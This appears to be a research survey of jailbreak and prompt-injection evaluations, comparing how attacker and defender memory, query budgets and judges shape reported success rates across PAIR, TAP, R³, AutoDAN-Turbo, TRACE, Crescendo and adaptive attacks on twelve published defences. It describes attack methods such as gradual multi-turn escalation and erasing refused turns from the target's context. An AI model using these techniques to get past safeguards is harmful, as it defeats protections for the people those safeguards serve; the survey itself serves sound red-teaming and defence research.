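Repeated tries could explain the rise from 35% to 86% without any learning. Five independent tries, each with a 35% chance, would succeed at least once 1 − 0.65⁵ ≈ 88% of the time. But this calculation assumes that every request is equally hard. If some requests almost never work, repeated tries would give less than 88%, so part of the rise may come from the conversation. The published figures aren't enough to tell how large that part is.

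The judge is also a weak point. GPT-4o-mini graded the replies without large-scale human checks. It was one of the targets too, so the attack's 54% score against it comes from its grading of its own answers. The scoring formula is odd. It adds marks for refusing, being convincing and being specific, and counts a low total as a jailbreak. With positive weights, a more convincing harmful answer would be less likely to count as one. The code presumably works differently.

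*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 10,389 conversation scripts written in advance, each with two to six messages, covering 2,665 harmful aims. The target remembers the conversation, but the attacker has no history during the test.

The learning happened earlier, when Song and colleagues trained models to write attack scripts, tried the scripts on a panel of other models, and trained the script-writing models again on the scripts that worked. They also had another model rewrite scripts that worked on only part of the panel.

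A different attack model, ADV-LLM, wrote one-message versions of the same harmful aims to compare single-turn with multi-turn attacks. The multi-turn scripts succeeded more often, and the gap widened with more turns. In the five categories where single messages did worst, six-turn scripts raised the success rate by up to 44.8% (presumably percentage points).

This is better evidence than a comparison across papers because the aims match. However, different models wrote the two sets of attacks, and the multi-turn scripts had passed a selection process that favored success. Some of the gap probably comes from that selection rather than from the extra turns.

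The benchmark is more informative about attempts and judges. The results below are for one target, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and show the share of scripts that worked at least once when the testers repeated them:

| Judge | One trial | Within five trials | Within ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.6% | 66.5% | 77.9% |
| Llama Guard | 83.3% | 95.7% | 96.8% |

Neither side learned anything between trials, so the near-tripling of the score under the GPT-4o-mini judge came entirely from random variation in the target's replies. Under Llama Guard, the other judge, the score started so high that it had little room to rise. Neither judge was reliable on this target. In a sample that humans also labelled, Llama Guard flagged 60% of the harmless replies as harmful, and the GPT judge agreed with the humans only 13% of the time.

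Song and colleagues also replayed the MHJ conversations as fixed scripts. Each had succeeded for the person who wrote it. Against Llama 3.1 8B, Llama Guard and GPT-4o-mini each classified about half as successful on the first trial. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Llama Guard classified 40% as successful and GPT-4o-mini 70%. A score reported "on MHJ" therefore normally comes from a static attack set, and it can be far from what the same red-teamers would achieve if they could respond to the new target.

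### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker with history changes its next prompt when the last one fails. Security researchers usually call an attack adaptive only if the attacker also learns how the defence works and designs the attack to get around it.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

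All the attacks repeat the same loop: propose some attack text, score the result, select the best candidates, and update the method. They differ in who does the proposing and where the memory sits:

- The gradient attack uses the model's internals to adjust the text piece by piece. Nasr and colleagues consider such attacks unreliable and used this one on only one defence.
- In the reinforcement learning attack, a model makes five linked attempts per session and sees the reply and score after each. The researchers ran 32 sessions per sample and updated the attacker's weights across sessions. It therefore had at least 160 attempts per sample, with memory in both its context and its weights.
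- The search attack keeps a database of earlier attempts with their scores. At each step it shows some of them to Gemini 2.5 Pro and asks for an improved version. It can make up to 800 queries.
- The human attack was an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it processed their text.

The researchers chose the attack they expected to work best for each defence. In the table, search results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro unless the row names another model.

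| Defence | How it works | Strongest reported automated result |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text with special delimiters | Search, 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search, 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimization | Reinforcement learning, 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to break off harmful output | Reinforcement learning, 100% |
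| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | Reinforcement learning, every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Does the same for a model that works as an agent | Search on its own 70B model, 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Screens text with a separate classifier | Search, 90% |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | Search, 94% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | Search, 71% |
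| Model Armor | Screens text with a separate classifier | Search, 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a detector model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning, over 80% accuracy on the attacker's substitute task |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's task and looks for repeated actions | Search on Llama 3.3 70B, 95% |

The most striking increase in attack success was against the defenses Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, from as low as 1% to above 95%. The low figure comes from the static attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office and travel tasks while attackers plant text in the material it reads. That attack uses a single fixed template, whereas the high figure comes from a search that can try 800 texts.

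Success rates before and after the search also depend on the underlying model. The 1% is for Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign 70B, which had already been trained to resist prompt injection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the template beat Spotlighting 28% of the time before any search. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded only 47% of the time against Spotlighting and 69% against Prompt Sandwiching.

On GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, the static template never worked, while the search succeeded 75% of the time. A developer who added a useless defence and ran only the template could therefore have reported a perfect result. The search's success rate fell to 47% with Spotlighting, which suggests that the defence helped a little, although Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness. They ran one search per scenario and report high variance between runs, so the difference may be partly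 noise.

Results on MELON show most clearly how much an attacker gains from knowing a defence's design. MELON relies on the attacker not knowing about its second run, in which the agent gets a request to summarize the material instead of the user's task. A search attack without this knowledge still succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B, because it found by chance texts that took effect only in the real run. When the researchers gave the attacker the paper and the implementation, it quickly began producing such texts deliberately, and success rose to 95%. Both attacks had a memory of earlier attempts, so the additional 19 points are a rough measure of how much design knowledge helped against one defence on one model.

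The reinforcement learning attacker received the methods section of each defence's paper. Against the classifiers, the search attacker saw the detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might not see. The human participants broke every challenge, even though they didn't know which defences they faced or whether there was one.

The human success rate in that last result depends heavily on whether it is counted by group, person or submission. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that humans and the search attack both tried, so the humans scored 100% as a group, against 69% for the search. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Counted by submission, success ranged from roughly 0 to 44%, depending on the model and the defence.

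None of the 12 defences keeps a record of earlier queries, so an attacker can fail hundreds of times without penalty. Nasr and colleagues allow this deliberately, because they are testing whether a defence can be broken, not how much work it takes. The median number of queries before the first success gives some idea of the work involved. For Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro the median was 14, so a limit of 14 queries would have cut the attack success rate from 99% to around 50%. On GPT-5 Mini the median was about 74, and a limit of 74 would have left a success rate of roughly 24%. Under a limit of 15 attempts, the two models would look much further apart than the 800-query scores suggest.

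### Scores from 2026

Newer models do better on many of these tests, but their results vary widely. *Proprietary Problems*, published in May 2026 by two Cisco researchers (Conley and Chang, 2026), reports single-turn and multi-turn results for 15 closed models. Single-turn attacks succeeded 2% to 65% of the time, depending on the model, and multi-turn attacks succeeded 8% to 88% of the time.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
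|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |

All three Nova models in the study did better under multi-turn attack than under single-turn attack, by 26 to 35 points, which suggests that more turns and more memory don't always help the attacker. One possible explanation is that the earlier messages gave these models enough context to recognize the attack. Another is that the two tests used different requests, since Conley and Chang compare a bank of 2,006 single prompts per model with a separate set of multi-turn attacks. They don't try to identify the cause.

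The multi-turn score is also unusual because it is the share of attacks that worked, not the share of conversations. The test has 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or almost five per conversation, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be higher. The success labels come from Cisco's existing evaluation process, and Conley and Chang did not check them again. They tested the models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product, so their results are claims about the models, not about finished products.

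*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026), a July article on the news site The Next Web that draws on the Wall Street Journal, describes a narrower Cisco test. Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by steering the conversation gradually. This shows that short attacks can work, but not how often they do. The headline also gives a success rate of 88%, but this is probably not the rate for biological weapons, because it matches the highest figure in the May report, which is for Grok and covers all kinds of harmful request.

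The most recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results for new models as they appear. It reports the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards, using both single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks:

| Model (November 2026) | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

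In Gray Swan's public competition of November 16 to 27, 2026, people attacked 24 models without knowing which was which. Attempts succeeded least often against GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%) and most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%).

Gray Swan's competition counts each user message as one attempt. Suppose an attacker uses nine messages to build up a harmless story and gets the prohibited answer on the tenth. Gray Swan would record one break in ten attempts, or 10%, whereas a test that scores whole conversations would record 100%. A patient attacker therefore lowers the per-message rate while doing more damage.

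Even 0.3% per message is a meaningful risk over a long campaign. If every message had an independent 0.3% chance, an attacker would need about 230 messages for an even chance of at least one break. According to the totals Gray Swan shows beside the competition, 4,508 red-teamers sent 5.7 million messages, an average of more than 1,200 each, which suggests that many sent far more than 230. (These totals cover 26 models rather than 24, so they may include some testing outside the ranking.) But only 1,179 of those red-teamers, about a quarter, broke anything. They averaged more than 130 breaks each, so the overall rate of 2.8% combines a minority who succeeded often with a majority who never did.

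### Comparing the answers

Two of these studies attacked the same defence, so their results come closest to a direct comparison. Li and colleagues call the defence RR, while Nasr and colleagues call it Circuit Breakers, and both teams used requests from HarmBench. PAIR, an automated attacker that remembers its earlier attempts, succeeded in 5.4% of cases. Human red-teamers succeeded in 51.7%, and the reinforcement learning attacker succeeded in 100%.

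All three attackers had memory, so having it can't explain the difference in their results. The humans were more skilled than PAIR and could hold a conversation. The reinforcement learning attacker was trained against the target and had a description of the defence, at least 160 attempts per sample, and a score based partly on the probabilities the target assigned to harmful text. The two teams also judged success differently and may have used different requests.

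The other gaps don't measure the effect of memory alone either. AutoAdv's rise from 35% to 86% reflects both memory and four extra turns, MultiBreak changes the model that writes the attacks, and the jump from 1% to 99% against Spotlighting came when a search replaced a single template. Each gap is still good evidence that a weak test can make a model or a defence look safer than it is. To isolate memory, a tester has to keep the attacker, the number of attempts and the judge the same and remove only the history, as Jain and colleagues did with their attacker.

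| Result | Attacker remembered | Defender remembered | Attempts | Attacker | Judge | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, automated | Varies; PAIR keeps earlier attempts | Nothing | Default settings of each attack | Six automated attacks | GPT-4o, then a human | 5–35% for the best attack on each open defence |
| Li and colleagues, human | Everything the person had tried | Current conversation, until a restart | Up to three people, 30 minutes each | Experienced red-teamers | Human reviewer, then GPT-4o | 52–88% |
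| Reddy and colleagues | Conversation and a file of past results | Current conversation | One turn, or up to five | Grok-3-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 35% and 86% on Llama 3.1 8B |
| Song and colleagues | Nothing during the test | Current conversation | One, five or ten trials per script | Scripts from trained models | Llama Guard or GPT-4o-mini | 27–83% in one trial |
| Nasr and colleagues, static | Nothing | Nothing | One template | Fixed text | Automatic check of the agent's actions | 0–35% |
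| Nasr and colleagues, search | Database of attempts and scores | Nothing | Up to 800 queries | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Automatic check, verified by hand | 47–100% |
| Nasr and colleagues, human | Own earlier submissions | Nothing | No fixed number | More than 500 competitors | Automatic check, with human review of appeals | 100% as a group; about 0–44% per submission |
| Conley and Chang, multi-turn | Current conversation | Current conversation | About five attacks per conversation | Five main conversational strategies | Cisco's existing labels | 8–88% of attacks |
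| Gray Swan, November competition | Own earlier messages | Current conversation | No fixed number; each message counts | Public competitors | Not given with the score | 0.3–11.4% of messages |

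## Setting the attacker's memory

An attacker can start every attempt from scratch, or bring notes, a library of tricks or weeks of training. A tester choosing among these needs to know what the attacker keeps from one round to the next, when that memory is erased, and how many queries went into building it before the first counted round.

### Independent attempts

The score of an attacker that keeps no record of earlier rounds depends heavily on randomness. The temperature setting controls how much a model's output varies, and at zero the model writes nearly the same text every time. At that setting, this attacker would send nearly the same message fifteen times, and any success after the first round would come from variation in the defender's replies. The tester should therefore set the attacker's temperature well above zero, report it, and check how many of the messages really differ.

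### Refining from past replies

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, which gives the attacker a transcript of its failed attempts. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers it without any earlier context, and a judge marks the reply as a success or a failure. After a failure, PAIR adds the prompt, the reply and the mark to the attacker's chat history. The attacker then assesses what went wrong and writes a new prompt.

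In practice this memory is short. PAIR defaults to 30 separate streams of at most three rounds each, and the streams don't share their failures. The attacker therefore never sees more than two earlier failures, and it makes up to 30 of its 90 queries with no history. Chao and colleagues chose this setup after trying longer streams. Most successes came on the first or second query, and beyond 50 rounds the success rate dropped because the attacker got stuck in a loop, so a longer transcript can evidently make an attacker worse.

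PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests against Vicuna, a small open model, 48% against GPT-4 and none against Claude 2.1. These scores don't show how much the transcript helped, because Chao and colleagues varied the attacker model, the number and depth of streams, and the instructions, but never removed the transcript. In their closest test, they dropped the instruction to assess each failure, and success against Vicuna fell from 93% to 87%. That drop may be noise, since what appears to be the same default setup scored 88% elsewhere in the paper.

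The choice of attacker model made a larger difference. Against Vicuna, Mixtral succeeded on 88% of requests, Vicuna on 78%, and GPT-3.5, the largest of the three, on only 69%. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training interfered and that the model was harder to keep to the required format.

### Tree search

TAP, from Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, extends PAIR from a chain to a tree. In each iteration:

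1. The attacker writes four variations of every surviving prompt.
2. An evaluator model discards variations that have drifted away from the goal, before the target sees them.
3. The target answers the rest, each without earlier context, and the evaluator scores the replies from 1 to 10.
4. The program keeps the ten highest-scoring branches and deletes the others.

With ten iterations the limit is 400 queries, though the average was below 30 for most targets.

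Each branch carries its own history, and new branches inherit a copy. When the program deletes a branch, it deletes that history too. The attacker therefore can't use a failure on one branch to improve an attempt on an unrelated one, and the lowest-scoring attempts, which may show most clearly what the target refuses, disappear first. Mehrotra and colleagues kept the histories separate so that branches could explore different strategies, and only the ranking by score connects them.

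TAP beat PAIR by a wide margin on most targets. Against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of requests with an average of 22.5 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 44% with an average of 47.1. Against Claude 3 Opus, the success rates were 60% for TAP and 24% for PAIR, but TAP used about twice as many queries as PAIR.

Mehrotra and colleagues also tested TAP without branching, repeating it up to 40 times per request. It succeeded on only 48% of requests against GPT-4 Turbo, 36 points below full TAP. This gap is probably weak evidence that a tree of histories beats a chain, because the chains were very short. The variant averaged 33.1 queries per request. Even if the 52% of requests that failed accounted for all of those queries, each would have used about 64, or 1.6 per repeat. The chains were probably this short because, with a single branch, one off-topic prompt ends the run. The attacker therefore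 seldom had more than one failure to learn from, and the gap is closer to a comparison between tree search and independent attempts.

### A compact summary

In PAIR and TAP, the target starts each attempt with no memory of earlier ones. R³, a method from Novikova and colleagues, works within one conversation. It deletes failed turns from the target's context but keeps a note of them for the attacker.

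After every reply, an evaluator model gives a risk score from 0 to 100, a verdict on whether the attack succeeded and a short explanation. The program rejects a turn if its score doesn't beat the best so far, but after ten rejections it accepts turns whatever their score. The attacker reads only the goal and its notes, a summary of at most 1,024 tokens that includes what the target has disclosed and which framings worked best.

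Novikova and colleagues compared R³ with three automated multi-turn attacks (Crescendo, GOAT and ActorAttack), using a smaller and a larger attacker model. Every method could query the target up to 20 times per run. The table shows results on 90 HarmBench requests for R³ with the larger attacker and for the best of the other methods with either attacker.

| Target | R³, one run | R³, success in any of five runs | Best other method, any of five runs |
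|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 42.2% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.4% | 41.1% | 13.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.1% | 27.8% | 13.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.4% | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 17.8% | 26.7% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.6% | 16.7% | 6.7% |

On a second set of 15 tasks, R³ scored 47 to 67% over five runs, depending on the target, while the best other method scored 27 to 47%. On three of the six targets in the table, one run of R³ beat five runs of every other method, so extra sampling can't explain its lead there. Novikova and colleagues say four in their discussion, but their results support three. The smaller attacker with a summary also beat every larger attacker without one on all six HarmBench targets.

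The methods differ in more than memory, so the three ablations are more informative. Each changes part of R³ but keeps the evaluator and 20-query budget the same. The scores are averages over two tests, GPT-4o on HarmBench and Llama 3 8B on the 15 tasks.

| Variant | What the attacker keeps of a failed turn | Does the target still see it? | Success in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full R³ | A note in the summary | No | 51.1% |
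| Raw conversation plus explanations | The evaluator's explanation | No | 48.3% |
| Raw conversation only | Nothing | No | 36.1% |
| Summary, with no turns removed | A note in the summary | Yes | 35.6% |

The cleanest comparison is between the attackers that score 36.1% and 48.3%. Both read the raw conversation and hide failures from the target, but the second also learns why each rejected turn failed, which adds about 12 points. The summary adds another 2.8 points, which is too small a difference to count for much, because the average weights both tests equally and one extra success on the 15 tasks would move it by 3.3 points. The attacker with the summary does use fewer tokens, 6,092 per task against 7,570 for the attacker that forgets its failures.

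In the last variant, the attacker and the target both keep the attacker's failures in memory, and the benefit disappears. Keeping a refusal in memory seems to help the attacker mainly when the target no longer has it.

The explanations also seem to be more useful than the scores. On HarmBench, a reply above 20 on the risk scale made later success two to five times as likely, but higher scores added little. Conversations that had peaked between 80 and 100 without succeeding went on to succeed 8.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for those that had peaked between 40 and 60. Summaries can also mislead. In some failed attacks, the attacker kept changing the subject and the summary recorded the new subject as the productive direction, so the attacker lost track of the original goal.

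The target models and the two Mistral models used as attackers all date from 2024. Novikova and colleagues left out newer models because of the cost, so nobody knows whether the 12-point gain would hold against a current one. The same model also served as evaluator, writing the explanations the attacker learned from, and as judge, deciding whether the attacker had succeeded. Some of the gain may therefore reflect learning what satisfies that judge.

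### A strategy library carried between targets

A summary lasts only until its episode ends, but *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gave the attacker a library that persists across episodes. A model compares pairs of logged attempts in which one scored higher than the other, and describes the difference as a named strategy with a definition and an example. The program stores each strategy under the reply to the weaker attempt.

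During an attack, the program looks up stored replies that resemble the target's latest one. From those, it picks the strategies that raised the score most and passes them to the attacker. If none of the strategies helped much, it tells the attacker to avoid them and try something else. In the first round, the target has not replied yet, so the attacker starts without a strategy.

Most of the learning happens before the test. After a warm-up on 50 requests, Liu and colleagues ran the attack through HarmBench's 400 requests five times, with up to 150 attempts per request in each pass. That allows up to 300,000 queries, though successful attacks stopped early. They then froze the library and scored one more pass over the same 400 requests. The average success rate over eight targets was 57.7%, compared with 22.8% for PAIR and 26.0% for TAP.

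Liu and colleagues gave the other methods the same total number of iterations as their attacker, but their attacker had already practised on the requests used to test it. Its success on requests from other collections was less than 4% lower, which suggests that the library holds general techniques rather than answers to particular requests.

A library built by one model can also be used by another. Liu and colleagues built a library of 21 strategies with Llama 2 7B as both attacker and target, then gave it unchanged to other attackers. With this library, Llama 2 7B succeeded 41.3% of the time against Llama 3 70B, and Llama 3 70B succeeded 58.8% of the time against a copy of itself. Letting the library grow during the new attacks raised the success rate by about 1 to 5 percentage points for most attackers, but not for Llama 2 7B, which found no new strategies. The experiment didn't test the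 attackers with an empty library, so the 17-point difference between the two may have little to do with memory.

Strategies can also fail on a new target. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran AutoDAN-Turbo as a baseline in *Not All Turns Matter*. The attack succeeded on 69 to 74% of requests against Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from 2024, but on only 2.5 to 5.5% against gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025. PAIR did about as badly on gpt-oss-20b. An old attack may therefore score low because it is out of date, rather than because the target is safe.

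To compare defenders fairly, the tester should start the attack on each one from the same frozen copy of the library. The report should list the models and requests used to build the library and the number of queries that took.

### Trained attackers

TRACE, the attack that He and colleagues propose, stores its experience in the model's weights. They use reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter attacker on conversations of up to five turns. During the test, the attacker receives the goal and the current conversation, but no notes from earlier episodes.

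Before training, this small model succeeded on 29.0% of requests, averaged over three targets and three collections. Its success rate was 72.4% after standard reinforcement learning and 85.0% after TRACE. A multi-agent attack that used GPT-4o as its attacker had a success rate of 38.4%.

Standard training gives every message in a successful conversation equal credit. TRACE removes one earlier exchange at a time, has the target answer the final message again, and measures how much less harmful the answer becomes. In 53% of cases the attack still worked after the exchange was removed, so about half of the shared history was unnecessary.

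Training can teach general skill, or it can teach the habits of one target. HarmBench results against Llama 3.1 8B give a rough way to separate them:

- The untrained attacker succeeded on 23.1% of requests.
- An attacker trained only against gpt-oss-20b succeeded on 56.0%.
- An attacker trained against Llama 3.1 8B itself succeeded on 79.7%.

About 33 points of the gain came with practice on a different model, and another 24 with practice on the target. An attacker trained against both models at once reached 84.5%. Against closed models it had never attacked, it succeeded within five tries on 96.7% of requests to GPT-4o and 93.1% to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

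A tester using a trained attacker should report which models the attacker was trained against. If a real attacker could train against the target, as anyone can with open weights, the test attacker should too. Otherwise, the tester should exclude the target from the attacker's training.

### The design of *Adaptive Adversaries*

As part of their benchmark, Jain and colleagues compared an attacker with full history to the same attacker with only its history removed. None of the experiments above included this comparison.

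Each of its 21 scenarios gives the defender a role, a task and one input that the attacker controls, such as an invoice, a vendor's email or an author's reply to peer reviewers. Eleven scenarios test injected instructions, six test leaks of private data, and two test unsafe output, such as approving vulnerable code. The last two cover software packages and hidden instructions.

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each play both roles, which makes nine pairings. Each pairing has five battles per scenario, for a total of 945. The attacker writes every message live to a defender in a fresh session, and fixed checks on the output determine the result. In one scenario, for example, the attacker wins if the defender gives a certain vendor a security score of at least 70. The defender has no tools, so the checks measure what it writes rather than any action.

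Jain and colleagues revised the scenarios during development to separate strong models from weak ones and to let attacks succeed over several rounds. This makes the test sensitive, but it also selects tasks in which history can help, so the effect of history could be smaller on an arbitrary set of tasks.

Attackers differed as much as defenders. As attacker, Opus won 53 of its 315 battles, Gemini won 38 and GPT-5.4 won 17. The attacker's program also matters. In a related competition, every entrant used the same small model, gpt-oss-20b, and supplied the code that wrote its prompts and managed its memory, but success rates varied by 23 points between attackers.

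### The history control

For the control, Jain and colleagues used three scenarios, with Opus and GPT-5.4 as both attackers and defenders. The attacker saw its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and the scorer's feedback in one arm, and none of these in the other. Each of the 12 combinations of scenario, attacker and defender had three battles per arm, of up to 15 attempts each.

Attackers with history won 13 of 36 battles, and attackers without it won none of 36. Fisher's exact test, which measures how easily chance could produce such an uneven split, gives p ≈ 0.00007. Two of the wins are doubtful because the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but excluding them still leaves 11 wins to none. An attacker without memory could still succeed occasionally, since the 95% interval for its true success rate runs up to 9.6%.

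The breakdown by attacker changes the picture:

| Scenario | Opus with history | GPT-5.4 with history | Both without history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve vulnerable code | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 12 |
| Put a forbidden account number in meeting tasks | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 12 |
| Reveal another user's password | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 12 |
| Total | 11 of 18 | 2 of 18 | 0 of 36 |

Almost all of the evidence comes from Opus. For GPT-5.4 alone, 2 of 18 against 0 of 18 gives p ≈ 0.5, which is no evidence of an effect. The difference between the two attackers is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.005 for 11 against 2). So the result supports a claim about Opus with a transcript, and the value of a transcript depends on which model is attacking.

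GPT-5.4 may still be able to use its history. All 17 of its wins in the main experiment came from three scenarios, and the control included only one of them, the password. In the other two, GPT-5.4 got a game merchant to give goods away and a support assistant to include a forbidden referral code. A control on those scenarios might have shown a larger effect. Safety training may also hold GPT-5.4 back, as Chao and colleagues suspected of GPT-3.5, because an attacker that refuses to write a manipulative message gains nothing from remembering the previous one.

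The control also can't show which part of the record helped. An attacker with history can avoid repeating itself even if it learns nothing about the defender, while one without history may keep sending versions of its most obvious opening. Openings almost never worked in the main experiment. Jain and colleagues left some sampling settings at the providers' defaults, so it isn't clear how varied the history-free attempts were.

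Two more arms would help separate these effects. In one, the attacker would see its own earlier messages but not the replies. If it did nearly as well as the attacker with full history, most of the benefit would come from avoiding repetition. In the other, the attacker would have no history but would be told to vary its approach, or be given a different approach for each of the 15 attempts. This is a stronger and arguably fairer baseline, because a real attacker without feedback would be unlikely to send the same idea 15 times. A further arm could show the attacker the replies but withhold the scorer's feedback, which attackers in most deployments wouldn't receive.

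The R³ ablation covers part of this gap. Its attacker gained 12 points from learning why turns failed, while the attacker in the history control gained 36 points from seeing the full record. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but one would expect a smaller gain in R³, since its forgetful attacker could still see the turns that had gone well.

The new arms would need more battles than the 36 per arm in the history control, which were enough only because the baseline scored zero. If the attacker with full history wins 36% of the time and a better baseline wins 15%, a tester needs roughly 70 battles per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

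## Setting the defender's memory

A persistent session can expose an attacker's repeated attempts, but it also gives the attacker the defender's own replies to build on.

### Crescendo

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, introduced Crescendo, the best-known attack that depends on the defender remembering earlier turns. The attacker opens with a harmless question related to the forbidden topic, then uses each later message to ask the model to go a little further with something it has just written. In one illustration, the attacker asks about a topic, asks what people with a certain concern about it might say, has the model turn those quotations into an article, and finally writes "make it angry". No single message states the aim, so a filter that reads only the user's messages has little to detect.

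To see how much the attack depends on earlier turns, Russinovich and colleagues tried to get Llama 2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word. The first message asks for a short history of English profanity, the second asks for a short history of the word, and the third is "can you write a paragraph using it?" They measured the probability that the reply would start with "Sure", since this model's refusals usually start with "I".

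| Messages sent | Probability of compliance |
|---|---|
| Second only | 36.2% |
| First and second | 99.99% |
| Second and third | 17.3% |
| All three | 99.9% |
| All three, but the third names the word instead of saying "it" | Below 1% |

The last two rows have the same context up to the final message. The attack works when the attacker points to the model's earlier text and fails when the attacker supplies the offensive word. These results come from one conversation with one old model, and the first word of a reply is only a proxy for the rest.

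Even a single reply in the model's context can help both the attacker and the defender. When Russinovich and colleagues added the model's second reply to the context one sentence at a time, the model became steadily more likely to comply, except after a sentence that acknowledged the word was controversial.

Their automated version uses GPT-4 as the attacker and runs for up to ten rounds. If the target refuses, the program erases the question from the target's conversation but keeps it in the attacker's log, marked as refused. It can do this up to ten times per run. This removes evidence of the attack from the target's conversation while keeping the context that helps the attacker, as R³ later did.

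On 50 requests, Crescendo succeeded in 56.2% of runs against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Gemini Pro. PAIR, in which only the attacker remembers, succeeded in 40.0% and 33.0%, respectively. The two attacks differ in much more than the target's memory, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of that memory.

Other papers implement Crescendo with different rules. *PsychoPass* (2026) allows eight turns and two deletions. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) allows ten turns and ten deletions, and reports that 54.2% of attacks succeeded against the circuit-breaker defence. In an earlier study, a range of single-turn attacks succeeded against that defence an average of 3.8% of the time. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the attacker retries whenever the judge gives the lowest score. Published scores for Crescendo may therefore come from attackers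 with different control over what the target remembers.

### The two-by-two experiment

Jain and colleagues directly tested the effect of the defender's memory. Their attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, faced three defenders (Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) in three scenarios. The defender had either fresh sessions or a persistent session, and the attacker's instructions were written for either a series of new sessions or one continuing session, which gave four arms. Each arm had six battles for every combination of scenario and defender, so there were 54 battles per arm and 216 in total.

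| Attacker's instructions | Fresh-session defender | Persistent-session defender |
|---|---|---|
| Written for new sessions | 31 of 54 (57.4%) | 17 of 54 (31.5%) |
| Written for one continuing session | 2 of 54 (3.7%) | 8 of 54 (14.8%) |

With the first set of instructions, memory cut the attack success rate by 26 points (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.01). With the second set, it raised the rate by 11 points, from 2 of 54 battles to 8 of 54. That increase could be chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.09), and an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size would require roughly 105 battles per arm. There is stronger evidence that memory's effect differs between the two sets of instructions (Wald test, p ≈ 0.004).

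However, two of the four arms misinform the attacker. In the top right cell, it is told that every round is a new session, although the defender remembers everything. In the bottom left cell, it is told that the conversation continues, although the defender has seen none of it. The attacker's messages there presumably rely on earlier exchanges and would make little sense to the defender. The 3.7% may therefore mostly result from this mismatch, so the bottom row is weak evidence that memory harms a defender.

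In the fairest comparison available, memory still helps the defender, reducing the attacker's win rate from 57.4% to 31.5%. Comparing only the two arms with a correctly informed attacker gives a larger drop, from 57.4% to 14.8%, but as Jain and colleagues point out, those arms differ in both the defender's state and the attacker's instructions. That comparison probably also overstates the benefit of memory, because the attacker beat the persistent defender 8 times with instructions tailored to it and 17 times with the mistaken ones (p ≈ 0.07). A real attacker would use whichever instructions worked better, so 31.5% is the fairer figure for the persistent defender.

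The breakdown by scenario makes this benefit look much narrower. Each cell shows wins out of 18.

| Scenario | New-session instructions, fresh defender | New-session instructions, persistent defender | Continuing-session instructions, fresh defender | Continuing-session instructions, persistent defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a forbidden account number in meeting tasks (meetingnotes) | 13 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
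| Reveal another user's password (memleak) | 13 | 11 | 2 | 4 |
| Accept a paper that scored too low (paperaccept) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

Under the new-session instructions, the persistent defender lost 14 fewer battles than the fresh one, and the meeting scenario accounted for 12 of the 14. In the other two scenarios combined, the attacker won about as often against a fresh defender (18 of 36 battles) as against a persistent one (16 of 36).

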